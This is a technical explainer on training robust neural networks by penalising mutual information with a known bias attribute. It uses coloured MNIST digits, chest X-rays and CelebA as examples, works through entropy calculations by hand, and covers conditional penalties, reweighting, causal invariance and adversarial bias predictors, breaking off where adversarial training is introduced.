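# Minimising mutual information with a known bias to train robust neural networks

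## What does it mean for a network to carry information about a known bias?

Minimising mutual information with a known bias is a way of training a neural network so that its predictions do not depend on an attribute of the data that ought to be irrelevant. In training sets, such an attribute often correlates with the correct answer by accident. If most of the patients with a certain disease in a hospital's X-ray archive happen to be men, a network can score well on that archive by recognising sex, and then fail on patients elsewhere. If the attribute is known and labelled on every example, the training objective can include a term for the mutual information between the attribute and the network's internal features. Mutual information measures how much one variable reveals about another, and it is zero exactly when the two are independent. The network is then trained to do the task while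 keeping this term small.

### Coloured digits

The usual illustration uses MNIST, a public collection of small greyscale images of handwritten digits. In *Learning Not to Learn*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2018) gave each digit its own colour and tinted every training image a shade close to its digit's colour, so that all the zeros were reddish and all the ones roughly teal. They coloured the test images at random. Both colour and shape therefore predict the digit in training, but only shape does at test. When they then tinted all the test images a single colour, an ordinarily trained network's predictions followed the colour. Its predictions for images in the teal of the ones were even much the same as for images in the similar blue of the threes.

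Here the digit is the **target label** (Y), which the network should predict. The colour is the **bias attribute** (B), a known, labelled property of the input that correlates with the target label in the training data but should not determine the prediction. This is a **spurious correlation**, meaning that it may vanish or reverse when the network is used. A red zero follows the correlation, so it is an **aligned** example, while a teal zero is a **conflicting** one. All examples with the same values of Y and B form a **group**. The network has two parts. The first turns an image into a vector of numbers, the **embedding** (Z), and the second, often a single layer, computes the prediction from that vector alone.

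### Why colour wins

Where colour and shape both fit the training data perfectly, the task loss does not favour shape. *Learning from Failure* (Nam, Cha and colleagues, 2020) showed, by swapping the two roles, that the network relies on whichever is easier to learn. With colour and digit aligned in 99% of the training examples, a network trained to recognise digits got 50.3% right on test images in which the two were unrelated, against 96.4% after training on unbiased data. A network trained to recognise the colour, with the digit as the bias attribute, got 99.97%. The correlation therefore did harm only when colour was the bias. In that case, the loss on aligned examples quickly fell to zero, while the loss on conflicting examples rose before it fell. Stronger correlations did more damage, with digit accuracy dropping from 77.6% when 95% of examples were aligned to 35.3% when 99.5% were.

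Two papers from 2026 make "easier" more precise. Part of the explanation is how much of the image the bias affects. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) reports that, in a two-class version of the coloured digits, the difference between the average red and the average green image made up 25.4% of all the variance in the raw pixels. In *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, Lim, Kim and Moon (2026) studied how fast a network fits each pattern in its data. In their analysis, the remaining error along a pattern shrinks as e^(−ηκt), where η is the learning rate, t is time and κ is the pattern's eigenvalue under the "neural tangent kernel", which describes how a training step on one example changes the output on another. Patterns shared by a large cluster of examples have a large κ, so the network fits the shortcut first. The shortcut also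 keeps a larger weight in the finished network. The proofs cover only linear networks on idealised clusters, though measurements on ResNet-18, a standard image network, were consistent with them.

LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026), in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, proved something similar for a small nonlinear network. The label depends on whether two input bits differ, and a third bit agrees with the label in most examples. Gradient descent learns the third bit first, exponentially fast, and this suppresses learning of the real rule. As the input grows, accuracy tends to 100% on the aligned examples and to zero on the conflicting ones. The theorem assumes that the share of conflicting examples tends to zero. With a fixed share, preliminary evidence suggests that the network eventually learns the rule but does not forget the shortcut. A network can therefore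 become fairly accurate and still carry the attribute in its embedding.

More data of the same kind sometimes fixes this. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026) models training as a search for the shortest total description of the training labels. The total is the length of the rule's description, which is fixed, plus an amount per example for the rule's errors. A colour rule is short but inaccurate, so it gives the shortest total on small datasets. A shape rule is longer but more accurate, so it gives the shortest total once there are enough examples. The predicted switching points closely tracked those of real networks (correlation 0.976). But for the same reason, more data can also move networks away from shape. When the images also carried intricate watermarks that predicted the label better than shape did, networks trained on larger datasets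 switched from shape to the watermarks.

The same problem occurs with real images. In *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging*, Müller and Berens (2026) trained networks to detect pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs) in chest X-rays, which they selected so that patient sex correctly predicted disease in 95% of them. With plain training, the AUROC (where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect) was 79 on a balanced test set, where the correlation is absent, and 46 on an inverted one, where it is reversed.

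### Measuring information in bits

A case small enough to work by hand makes the definitions concrete. Let the target label be "low" for digits 0 to 4 and "high" for digits 5 to 9, and let the colour be red or blue, as in one of the datasets that Lim and colleagues use. Both labels and both colours are equally common, and 95% of the examples are aligned. The four groups then have these shares of the training set:

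| | Red | Blue |
|---|---|---|
| Low digit | 0.475 | 0.025 |
| High digit | 0.025 | 0.475 |

The definitions that follow are standard, and Scarlett (2025), in *CS5275 Lecture 8*, sets them out with proofs. Learning that an event of probability p has happened yields log₂(1/p) bits of information, so rare events tell more. **Entropy** is the average of this over all the values of a variable, and measures how uncertain the variable is:

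H(Y) = Σ p(y) log₂ (1/p(y))

Two equally likely labels give H(Y) = 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 1 = 1 bit. **Conditional entropy** is the uncertainty that remains, on average, once another variable is known:

H(Y|B) = Σ p(b) H(Y|B=b)

Among red images, the label is low with probability 0.475/0.5 = 0.95 and high with probability 0.05. The remaining uncertainty about the label is 0.95 × log₂(1/0.95) + 0.05 × log₂(1/0.05) = 0.070 + 0.216 = 0.286 bits. The figure is the same for blue images by symmetry, so H(Y|B) = 0.286 bits.

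**Mutual information** is the drop from the first quantity to the second:

I(Y;B) = H(Y) − H(Y|B) = 1 − 0.286 = 0.714 bits

Knowing the colour removes more than 70% of the uncertainty about the label. The measure is symmetric, so the label reveals exactly as much about the colour. (Training code usually takes natural logarithms and works in nats. One bit is 0.693 nats, which makes this value 0.495.) An equivalent formula compares the actual share of each group with the share it would have if label and colour were independent:

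I(Y;B) = Σ p(y,b) log₂ [ p(y,b) / (p(y) p(b)) ]

If the two variables were independent, every cell would hold 0.25. The two aligned cells contribute 0.95 × log₂(1.9) = 0.880, and the two conflicting cells contribute 0.05 × log₂(0.1) = −0.166, which again gives 0.714. In a balanced test set, every cell's ratio to 0.25 is 1, so every logarithm is 0 and the mutual information is 0. An inverted test set, with 95% of its examples conflicting, also gives 0.714, because mutual information measures the strength of a dependence but not its direction.

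The same definition applies to the embedding. I(Z;B) is the number of bits that Z reveals about the colour, and it cannot exceed H(B), which is 1 bit here. **Conditional mutual information** counts only what Z adds for someone who already knows the label:

I(Z;B|Y) = H(B|Y) − H(B|Z,Y)

The **chain rule** ties the two together. The information that Z and Y jointly hold about B splits into what one of them reveals alone and what the other then adds:

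I(Z,Y;B) = I(Y;B) + I(Z;B|Y) = I(Z;B) + I(Y;B|Z)

If an embedding Z records only the colour, Z and the label together reveal the colour completely, so they carry 1 bit of information about it. The label alone carries 0.714 bits, which leaves I(Z;B|Y) = 0.286 bits. If we count Z first instead, it supplies the full bit and the label adds nothing.

Last comes the **data-processing inequality**, by which processing can lose information but never create it. A network computes its embedding from the image X, and its prediction Ŷ from the embedding, so

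I(Ŷ;B) ≤ I(Z;B) ≤ I(X;B)

If the embedding Z holds no information about the colour, no classifier placed on top of it can use the colour, however powerful that classifier is. The inequality also gives a lower bound, because Z must contain at least as much information about the attribute as any guess made from Z. In the X-ray experiment, Müller and Berens reserved part of the embedding for the disease. After plain training, a nearest-neighbour classifier applied to that part identified the disease with 68% accuracy and the patient's sex with 85%. If the sexes are equally common, 85% accuracy leaves at most 0.61 bits of uncertainty about sex, so the features meant for the disease held at least 0.39 bits of information about it.

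### Why correlation is not enough

Linear correlation is much simpler to compute and could be pushed to zero instead. But it captures only straight-line relationships, as *NMINE* (2026) points out, while mutual information also captures nonlinear ones. Suppose one coordinate of the embedding is 0 for every red image, and for blue images is −1 half the time and +1 the other half. If red is coded as 0 and blue as 1, the coordinate's correlation with colour is zero, because the coordinate averages zero for both colours. Yet the coordinate determines the colour, so the mutual information is 1 bit, the most it can be. The next layers of a network could recover the colour by taking the coordinate's absolute value.

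### The objective

Ragonesi, Volpi and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Unbiased Representations via Mutual Information Backpropagation*, begin with a strict requirement: minimise the task loss subject to I(Z;B) = 0. They then relax it into a penalty, which gives the general form of the method:

minimise task loss + λ I(Z;B)

The task loss is typically cross-entropy, which measures how badly the predicted probabilities fit the labels. The weight λ sets the strength of the penalty relative to the task loss, and λ = 0 gives ordinary training. An embedding that maps every image to the same vector would minimise the penalty alone, so the task loss is needed to preserve useful features. It is unclear how far the two terms can be reconciled, because the label and the attribute are correlated in the training data, and removing information about the attribute may also remove some information about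 the label.

Kim and colleagues had already proposed this objective for biased image data, optimising it with a second network trained to predict the attribute. They penalised the embedding Z rather than the final prediction because the training data are no longer biased for the classifier if the embedding contains no information about the attribute. Penalising Z also updates every layer that computes it. This is useful in practice because *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks* (Tsoy and Konstantinov, 2025) found that shortcut learning is spread across the network rather than confined to one block of layers.

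To use the method, someone must already have identified the attribute, and the training examples must be labelled with its values. These labels can be easy to obtain. Kim and colleagues derived their colour labels automatically, by shrinking each image and rounding its colour values to eight levels, and records of age or sex often come with the data. In other cases people have to label the examples by hand. Nam and colleagues call this laborious and expensive, which is why they sought a method without attribute labels. The penalty doesn't require images from the setting where the network will be used, or an estimate of what the correlation will be there.

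### Why nobody can simply compute the penalty

Mutual information took a few lines of arithmetic for the four-cell table because the probabilities were known. For an embedding, the formula requires the probability of each colour given each possible vector Z, which is unknown and which Kim and colleagues treat as intractable. We can't estimate it by counting, because two images almost never produce the identical vector. Each observed vector would appear with a single colour and seem to determine it, so the estimate would be the full 1 bit even if the embedding had nothing to do with colour.

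Grouping similar vectors into bins quickly requires more data than is available. Splitting each of 64 coordinates into two halves makes about 18 billion billion bins, but MNIST has only 60,000 training images. *Accurate Estimation of Mutual Information in High Dimensional Data* (2025) states that the number of samples needed for traditional estimation grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. Nearest-neighbour methods, which avoid bins, work well in low dimensions but fail on raw high-dimensional data, according to *Towards Diverse and Comprehensive Benchmarks for Mutual Information Estimation* (2026). The same benchmark found that no neural estimator is best in all cases. It also warns that some neural estimators need exponentially more samples as the true mutual information rises, but this matters less for a two-valued attribute, which limits the mutual information to 1 bit.

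Training also requires the mutual information estimate to be differentiable, so that its gradient can be used to update the network's weights. The estimate must also be kept up to date, because each weight update changes the distribution of Z, and an estimate that was accurate a few hundred steps ago may no longer be.

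## Does removing information about the bias also remove information about the label?

In the two-colour digit example, label and colour share 0.714 bits of information in the training data. An embedding that contains all the label information therefore also contains 0.714 bits about the colour, and removing all the colour information would remove part of the label information. How much label information is lost depends on the strength of the correlation and on λ.

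### The cost of full independence

An upper limit on what survives follows from the chain rule. Z cannot reveal more about Y alone than about Y and B together:

I(Z;Y) ≤ I(Z;Y,B) = I(Z;B) + I(Z;Y|B)

The last term is what Z adds about the label for someone who already knows the attribute. It cannot exceed the uncertainty that remains at that point, H(Y|B), so

I(Z;Y) ≤ I(Z;B) + H(Y|B)

If the penalty drives I(Z;B) to zero, Z can hold at most H(Y|B) = 0.286 bits about the label, out of the 1 bit needed to identify it.

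Privacy researchers use the same inequality. *Bounds for Privacy-Utility Trade-off with Non-zero Leakage* (2022) considers publishing information about useful data Y while leaking at most ε bits about private data B. The published information about Y is then at most H(Y|B) + ε. *Extended Functional Representation Lemma* (2024) notes that this maximum is attainable when B is a function of Y. For example, suppose the label is one of ten equally common digits (3.32 bits) and the attribute is whether the digit is low or high (1 bit). An embedding that records only the digit's position within its half, from first to fifth, contains no information about the attribute and keeps the other 2.32 bits about the label.

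In the running example the colour is not a function of the label, and the true maximum is lower than 0.286 bits. Zhao, Dan and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Limits and Tradeoffs in Invariant Representation Learning*, derive it exactly for a two-valued label and attribute, assuming that the input determines both:

maximum of I(Z;Y) when I(Z;B) = 0: H(Y) − Δ H(B)

Here Δ is the share of low digits among red images minus the share among blue ones, which is 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.9. That leaves 1 − 0.9 = 0.1 bits.

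An embedding with three values achieves this. The value "low" covers all the blue low digits (2.5% of the data) and an equal number of red low digits. The value "high" covers all the red high digits and an equal number of blue high digits. The value "undecided" covers the other 90% of the data, which is half red low digits and half blue high digits. Red and blue are equally common within each value, so Z contains no information about colour, and it determines the label for only a tenth of the examples.

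A classifier on top of this embedding gets that tenth right and has to guess on the rest, so its accuracy on the training distribution is 0.10 + 0.45 = 55%. No predictor independent of colour can do better. Such a predictor must answer "low" for the same share q of red and blue images. Since 95% of red images are low, its error rate on red is at least 0.95 − q, and on blue it is at least q − 0.05. These add up to at least 0.9, so the average error is at least 45%. *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations* (2019) proves a general lower bound of this kind on the joint error. *Conditional Learning of Fair Representations* (2019) states a consequence: at least one of the two groups (here, colours) must have an error rate of Δ/2 or more.

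On balanced data the same classifier scores higher, at about 76%, because it gets every conflicting example right and 0.50/0.95 = 52.6% of the aligned ones. On the inverted test set it would score about 98%. But its predictions still depend on colour. On balanced data it answers "low" for 26% of red images and 74% of blue ones, so it now links colour to the label in the opposite direction. Its predictions were independent of colour only on the training distribution, where this reversed link exactly offset the original correlation.

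### Why a moderate penalty can still work

The strict requirement with which Ragonesi and colleagues begin, I(Z;B) = 0, would carry this cost. Their relaxed version, with a penalty weighted by λ, need not. The chain rule, written in both orders, gives

I(Z;B) + I(Y;B|Z) = I(Y;B) + I(Z;B|Y)

If Z determines Y, then Y has nothing to add once Z is known, and the second term vanishes:

I(Z;B) = I(Y;B) + I(Z;B|Y)

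The first term on the right depends only on the training data, so it is 0.714 bits for any embedding. The second term is the excess, which is the information Z holds about colour beyond what the label implies. As long as Z keeps all the information about the label, the penalty can only remove the excess. Zhao and colleagues prove a matching result, that an embedding that keeps all the label information must hold at least I(Y;B) of information about the attribute.

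It remains to show that the objective favours keeping the label. For any embedding, I(Y;B|Z) is at most H(Y|Z), so

I(Z;B) ≥ I(Y;B) + I(Z;B|Y) − H(Y|Z)

Now suppose that the penalty is the exact mutual information, that cross-entropy is in the same units, and that the image determines the label. With the best possible classifier on top of Z, the cross-entropy equals H(Y|Z). Substituting the inequality into the objective gives

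H(Y|Z) + λ I(Z;B) ≥ λ I(Y;B) + (1 − λ) H(Y|Z) + λ I(Z;B|Y)

For λ between 0 and 1, none of the terms on the right is negative, so the objective is at least λ I(Y;B). An embedding that records only the label reaches this value. Any other optimum must also make the last two terms zero, so it keeps the whole label, H(Y|Z) = 0, and carries no information about the bias beyond what the label gives, I(Z;B|Y) = 0. If the code computes cross-entropy in nats and the penalty in bits, the threshold on λ falls from 1 to 0.693.

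Above λ = 1 the factor (1 − λ) is negative and the guarantee lapses. What happens next depends on the data. In the running example, moving an aligned example to an "undecided" value costs 1 bit of label information and at first saves 1 − log₂(1/0.95) = 0.926 bits of colour information. The exchange lowers the objective once λ exceeds 1/0.926 = 1.08. The saving shrinks as more examples move, so the best embedding changes gradually, and the label information that it keeps is 0.05/(1 − 2^(1/λ − 1)) bits. The optimum for several values of λ is as follows:

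| λ | Label information kept (bits) | Colour information left (bits) | Accuracy on balanced data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 1.08 | 1 | 0.714 | 100% |
| 1.2 | 0.458 | 0.230 | 86% |
| 1.5 | 0.242 | 0.064 | 80% |
| 2 | 0.171 | 0.022 | 78% |
| 5 | 0.117 | 0.002 | 77% |
| No limit | 0.100 | 0 | 76% |

Raising λ from 1.08 to 1.2 already removes more than half of the label information. An experimenter who looked only at how little colour information remained would prefer the bottom rows.

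The guarantee also fails if the image does not determine the label. *Out-of-distribution Generalization in the Presence of Nuisance-Induced Spurious Correlations* (Puli, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) uses coloured digits in which shape gives the correct label only 75% of the time and colour gives it 90% of the time. Colour therefore adds information about the training labels beyond what shape provides. If shape and colour are independent given the label, an embedding of shape alone leaves 0.811 bits of uncertainty about the label and holds 0.119 bits about colour. An embedding of both leaves 0.399 bits of uncertainty and holds 1 bit about colour. The second embedding has the lower objective whenever λ is below about 0.47, so a weak penalty may leave the shortcut in place when labels are noisy.

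### When label and attribute always coincide

The argument for small λ shows that the optimum carries no excess information, but it does not show that the optimum uses shape. With 5% conflicting examples, this follows, because colour alone cannot determine the label. Without any conflicting examples, it does not. If label and attribute determine each other throughout the training set, then I(Z;B) = I(Z;Y) for every embedding, and the objective becomes

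H(Y|Z) + λ I(Z;Y) = H(Y) − (1 − λ) I(Z;Y)

An embedding of shape and an embedding of colour both have I(Z;Y) = H(Y), so both score λ H(Y) and the objective does not distinguish between them. When λ is above 1, the best embedding is a constant, which carries no information about the label. Zhao and colleagues give the corresponding extreme case, in which strictly requiring I(Z;B) = 0 forces I(Z;Y) = 0.

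Kim and colleagues' coloured digits are close to this case, except that the attribute also includes small variations in each digit's shade. The penalty therefore discourages embeddings that copy the exact shade, because they carry excess information. But an embedding that records only which of the ten colours is present carries no excess information and scores as well as one that records shape.

Any improvement on such data must therefore come from something other than the correlation. It could come from the finer detail in the attribute, since a feature that identifies the colour but ignores the shade may be harder to learn than one that copies the pixel values. It could also come from the architecture, which may make some features easier to compute than others, or from training that stops well short of the optimum. None of these effects carries over reliably to a new dataset.

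### Penalising only the excess

The problem comes from the part of I(Z;B) that the label implies. One fix is to leave that part out by penalising I(Z;B|Y) instead. An embedding that encodes only the label then has zero penalty, whatever the weight. In the running example, an embedding that encodes only colour has a penalty of 0.286 bits.

*Information-Theoretic Bias Reduction via Causal View of Spurious Correlation* (Seo, Lee and Han, 2022) proposes this penalty for image classifiers and justifies it with a causal diagram. On the direct path, which debiasing should close, the attribute affects the image and the image determines the embedding. On a second, "back-door" path, some background context influences both the attribute and the label, and the label affects the image and therefore the embedding. Any network that learns the task will carry information along the back-door path, so learning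 the task raises I(Z;B) even if the direct path is closed. Conditioning on the label blocks the back-door path and leaves only the direct one.

Seo and colleagues minimise I(Z,Y;B) instead of the conditional quantity I(Z;B|Y). By the chain rule, I(Z,Y;B) exceeds I(Z;B|Y) only by I(Y;B), which depends only on the data, so minimising either has the same effect on the embedding. Estimating I(Z;B|Y) as the difference I(Z;B,Y) − I(Z;Y) would require two separately trained estimators, and subtracting one from the other can make training unstable. Estimating I(Z,Y;B) requires only one, which takes the label as input along with the embedding.

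They tested this on CelebA, a set of about 200,000 celebrity photographs, with gender as the attribute and a penalty weight of 5. When the task was to recognise blond hair, the penalty lowered their measure of I(Z;B|Y) from 0.435 to 0.111. Worst-group accuracy rose from 53.2% to 67.4%, while average accuracy fell only from 95.1% to 94.5%. Adding the penalty to group DRO, which concentrates training on the worst-performing group, raised worst-group accuracy from 77.6% to 85.4%. When the task was to recognise smiles, which are only weakly linked to gender in these photographs, the measure fell from 0.126 to 0.011 and worst-group accuracy rose only from 88.6% to 89.0%.

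A weight of 5 would be far above the safe range for the unconditional penalty, but it doesn't cause the same harm with the conditional penalty. The conditional penalty can also help when labels are noisy. In the example with 75% reliable shapes, shape alone scores better than shape and colour together once the conditional penalty's weight exceeds about 0.88, and the experimenter can set it higher than that.

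Still, less information about the attribute did not always mean higher accuracy. For pale skin, Seo and colleagues also tried randomly changing a fifth of the training labels, a method that needs no attribute labels. It left more attribute information in the embedding than the penalty did (0.192 against 0.066), yet worst-group accuracy was higher (73.8% against 68.7%). They also raised worst-group accuracy for hair colour by 19 percentage points without changing the embedding, by retraining only the network's last layer with resampling to balance the classes.

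*Mining bias-target Alignment from Voronoi Cells* (Nahon, Nguyen and Tartaglione, 2023) penalises information about the bias only on conflicting examples, because on aligned examples the same penalty would also remove information about the class. Instead of attribute labels, the method uses the predictions of an ordinary network, taken at the point in training when its misclassified examples lie farthest from the region of their correct class. It then trains a second network with the penalty and with extra weight on the conflicting examples.

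Conditioning on the label has a practical drawback, because I(Z;B|Y) has to be estimated by comparing colours within each label, where one of the two colours is rare. In a batch of 256 images, the size Seo and colleagues used, each conflicting group in the running example would have about six images.

*The Pokémon Theorem* (Matsui Smola and Smola, 2026) proves that if a two-valued label and attribute are correlated, an embedding with both I(Z;B) = 0 and I(Z;B|Y) = 0 carries no information about the label. In the running example, conditional independence means that the distribution of Z given the label is the same for both colours. The distribution of Z is therefore 0.95 P(Z|low) + 0.05 P(Z|high) among red images and 0.05 P(Z|low) + 0.95 P(Z|high) among blue images. Unconditional independence requires these mixtures to be equal, which forces P(Z|low) = P(Z|high).

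They also show how much label signal can survive if the independence is only approximate. For a yes-or-no decision, they measure the signal as the true-positive rate minus the false-positive rate within one attribute value. It is at most (ε + ρ)/Δ, where ε is the difference in how often the two attribute values receive a "yes" and ρ is the larger of the differences in true-positive and false-positive rates. The 55% classifier reaches this limit exactly, with ε = 0, ρ = 0.474 and a signal of 0.474/0.9 = 0.526. Matsui Smola and Smola trained three kinds of encoder to remove sex or race from income and criminal-justice data. Most of the results fell well below the limit, which means the encoders lost more label signal than was necessary in those cases.

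### Balancing the data first

The conflict exists only because label and attribute are correlated in the training data. A second repair removes the correlation before applying the penalty, by giving each example the weight

w(y,b) = p(y) p(b) / p(y,b)

In the running example an aligned example has weight 0.25/0.475 = 0.526, and a conflicting one has weight 0.25/0.025 = 10. Each of the four groups then accounts for a quarter of the total. On the weighted data I(Y;B) = 0 and H(Y|B) = 1 bit, so the upper limit on label information no longer bites. The following table shows, in bits, how the penalties treat four simple embeddings:

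| Embedding records | I(Z;B), training data | I(Z;B\|Y), training data | I(Z;B), weighted data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Label | 0.714 | 0 | 0 |
| Colour | 1 | 0.286 | 1 |
| Both | 1 | 0.286 | 1 |

After weighting, the penalty is zero for encoding the label and the full 1 bit for encoding colour. This difference is much larger than the 0.286 bits under the conditional penalty.

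Weighting makes averages over the dataset noisier, as if the dataset were smaller, when a few examples have large weights. This is usually measured by the effective sample size, (Σw)²/Σw². With 95% of examples aligned, the average weight is 1 and the average squared weight is 0.95 × 0.526² + 0.05 × 10² = 5.26, so the effective size is 1/5.26, or 19%, of the original. Sixty thousand images would have an effective size of about 11,400. With two equally common labels and colours, the fraction is 4c(1 − c), where c is the share of conflicting examples. It falls to 4% when 99% of examples are aligned and to 2% at 99.5%. If a group is missing, its weight is undefined and weighting cannot help. The conditional penalty cannot help either when there are no conflicting examples, because I(Z;B|Y) is then zero for every embedding.

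### Which independence the data call for

Both repairs assume that the label should be free to carry its own information about the attribute. Whether this is right depends on how the data were generated. *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations* (Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues, 2021) defines counterfactual invariance as the requirement that the prediction for each example would stay the same if the attribute were different and everything else were equal. Ordinary datasets do not contain pairs of examples that differ only in the attribute, so nobody can check this requirement directly. But it implies a statistical independence that can be checked, and the kind of independence depends on the direction of cause and effect.

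In the coloured digits, the label and the colour both cause the image. The writer intends a digit, and someone chooses a colour. Veitch and colleagues call this the anti-causal case, because the classifier predicts a cause from its effect. An invariant predictor can use only the part of the image that the colour does not affect. That part depends on the label, so it correlates with colour in the training data, but the correlation disappears once the label is fixed. An invariant predictor is therefore independent of colour given the label, but there is no reason to expect unconditional independence. This fits the finding that Z = Y has I(Z;B|Y) = 0 but I(Z;B) = 0.714.

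In other datasets the input causes the label. For example, when a model predicts how many readers will mark a product review as helpful, the text causes the votes, and the attribute is the reviewer's sentiment. Suppose sentiment and helpfulness correlate only because of a hidden common cause, such as the type of product. Then the part of the text that sentiment does not affect is independent of sentiment, so the unconditional penalty is correct. Conditioning on the label would create a dependence between them, because separate causes of the same outcome become correlated once the outcome is known. If the correlation instead arose from how the examples were selected, and is purely spurious, the conditional penalty is correct again.

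Veitch and colleagues tested the theory by training BERT, a 2018 language model, with each penalty. They used maximum mean discrepancy, a measure of the difference between two distributions, instead of mutual information, and applied it to predictions instead of embeddings, but they note that the argument does not depend on the measure. In one anti-causal test, the model predicted review scores, and they planted an artificial attribute in the reviews by altering the words "the" and "a". They switched the attribute in each test review and counted how often the predicted label changed. The conditional penalty reduced this rate to 1.4%, while the lowest rate with the unconditional penalty was 2.8%. Strong unconditional penalties also badly damaged accuracy.

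They also swapped positive and negative adjectives in the test texts of natural reviews. In the anti-causal task, predicting whether a product belonged to the clothing category, the unconditional penalty made the network more sensitive to the swaps than using no penalty. For both this task and predicting helpfulness, accuracy under changed correlations was highest when the penalty matched the causal structure. In a third dataset, annotators had written sentences to contradict or follow from a given sentence, and words such as "not" strongly predicted contradiction. The conditional penalty greatly improved worst-group accuracy there, but the unconditional penalty did not improve on ordinary training.

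Passing the independence test does not prove invariance, because the test concerns whole distributions and individual predictions can still change when the attribute does. The causal diagram also has to be right, and the data alone do not determine which diagram applies. In fairness research, unconditional independence of the prediction from the attribute is called demographic parity, and independence given the label is called equalised odds. The choice between them in that field may rest on law or ethics rather than on the causes of the data.

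Work on current language models still uses the anti-causal picture. *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models* (2026) assumes it for biographies in which occupation is the label and gender the shortcut. The method has a language model rewrite each biography with a different gender and otherwise unchanged content, instead of penalising an embedding. The rewrites approximate the paired examples that Veitch and colleagues lacked.

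### Weights and a penalty together

With unlimited data, weighting alone would be enough in the simplest anti-causal case. In *Causally Motivated Shortcut Removal Using Auxiliary Labels*, Makar, Packer and colleagues (2021) assume that some part of the image carries everything the label contributes and is unaffected by the attribute. They prove that the best predictor on balanced data then uses only this part, and that its error is the same however strongly label and attribute correlate at test time. But a finite weighted dataset is noisy and a network can still fit the shortcut, so they add a penalty on the dependence between the embedding and the attribute, also measured by maximum mean discrepancy. They weight both the task loss and the penalty. On balanced data the best predictor is already independent of the attribute, so the penalty can rule out worse solutions without excluding it.

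Without the weights, requiring zero discrepancy excludes the best predictor. Makar and colleagues prove that, for a linear model trained on correlated data, the smallest discrepancy that still allows the best predictor is greater than zero. Their minimum discrepancy corresponds to the 0.714-bit minimum in the running example.

They tested the combination on chest X-rays, predicting pneumonia with patient sex as the attribute. In the training data, 90% of the women had pneumonia and 90% of the men did not. The AUROC figures, averaged over five runs, were:

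| Training method | Balanced test set | Test set like the training data |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 62 | 71 |
| Weights only | 69 | 86 |
| Unconditional penalty only | 70 | 75 |
| Conditional penalty only | 71 | 73 |
| Weights and unconditional penalty | 75 | 85 |

The unweighted penalties made performance more stable across the two test sets, but they scored at least 10 points lower than the weighted methods on data like the training set. The theory predicts this for the unconditional penalty but not for the conditional one, which is correct for anti-causal data. Makar and colleagues suspect that splitting small batches by label makes the conditional penalty too noisy to estimate well. Its score on the balanced test set had a standard error of 2.4 points, so the 4-point gap between it and the combined method is only suggestive.

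The combined method also did best in an experiment with photographs of birds pasted onto land or water backgrounds. The penalty helped even when bird and background were uncorrelated in the training data. With no shortcut to remove, the benefit came from building in the knowledge that the background is irrelevant.

Puli and colleagues consider a harder case where no part of the input is free of the attribute. Suppose the label is a number y, and the attribute b averages a times y, where a differs between datasets. The input has two features, y − b plus noise and y + b plus noise. Balancing the data makes b independent of y, and both features still help to predict y, but their relationships with y depend on a. The first feature averages (1 − a)y, so its link to the label reverses when a exceeds 1, and a predictor that learned to rely on it from balanced data can fail on other datasets. The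 sum of the two features is safe to use because b cancels out.

An unconditional penalty on I(Z;B) can miss features that mix label and bias information, even on balanced data. For example, a feature might record only whether a coloured digit is aligned or conflicting. On balanced data this feature is independent of colour, so I(Z;B) = 0, but together with the label it determines the colour, so I(Z;B|Y) = 1 bit.

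Puli and colleagues' method, nuisance-randomised distillation, therefore balances the data and then penalises I(Z,Y;B), the information that the embedding and label jointly contain about the attribute. Seo and colleagues minimise the same expression, but without balancing the data. On balanced data, I(Y;B) = 0, so the expression equals I(Z;B|Y). When it is zero, I(Z;B) is also zero, and the two kinds of independence no longer conflict. Puli and colleagues prove that the most informative embedding satisfying this joint independence performs at least as well as any other such embedding, whatever the correlation between label and attribute at test time.

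They tested the method with the correlation reversed at test time and a penalty weight of 1. On the coloured digits with noisy labels, ordinary training scored 10% and their method scored 75%, which is the most that shape alone allows. On birds and backgrounds the scores were 66% and 83%, against 90% for a network trained on data without the correlation. For pneumonia, they combined X-rays from two sources so that the source predicted the disease. Ordinary training scored 37% and their method 61%, where guessing gives 50%. The attribute in the last two tests was the border of the image, which is too varied to divide into groups. They therefore trained a model to predict the label from the border and derived the weights from its output. They also tried producing balanced data with a generative model instead of using weights. That version scored 68% on the digits and 41% on the X-rays, and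 its generated bird images were too poor to train a useful classifier.

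## How does training against a bias predictor lower mutual information?

Every penalty so far requires an estimate of how much the embedding reveals about the attribute. A second classifier, the **bias predictor**, can provide this estimate. It guesses the attribute from the embedding, and its loss converts directly into bits of mutual information. **Adversarial training** adjusts the predictor to lower this loss while adjusting the encoder (the layers that compute the embedding) to raise it.

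### From a classifier's loss to bits

The definition of mutual information can start from the attribute:

I(Z;B) = H(B) − H(B|Z)

H(B) depends only on the data and is 1 bit in the two-colour example. Lowering I(Z;B) therefore means raising H(B|Z), the uncertainty about colour that remains once the embedding is known. The true probabilities p(b|z) are unknown, but a bias predictor outputs its own probabilities q(b|z), and its cross-entropy loss is

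L(q) = average of log₂ (1/q(b|z))

This loss equals H(B|Z) plus the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between p and q, a measure of how far apart two distributions are. The divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are identical. Hence

I(Z;B) ≥ H(B) − L(q)

with equality only for the ideal predictor, q = p. Barber and Agakov, in *The IM Algorithm*, derived this bound in 2003, and *On Variational Bounds of Mutual Information* (2019) starts from it in a framework that also covers later neural estimators.

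Suppose that the embedding records only whether the digit is low or high, so that it carries 0.714 bits about the colour. The ideal predictor gives a probability of 95% to the colour that usually goes with the label. Other predictors have a higher loss, and so give a lower bound on the same 0.714 bits:

| Probability given to the usual colour | Loss (bits) | Lower bound on I(Z;B) (bits) |
|---|---|---|
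| 95% (ideal) | 0.286 | 0.714 |
| 80% | 0.422 | 0.578 |
| 99.9% | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 50% | 1 | 0 |
| 5% | 4.11 | −3.11 |

Adversarial training puts this bound in the place of the mutual information. The encoder and the label classifier minimise

task loss − λ L(q)

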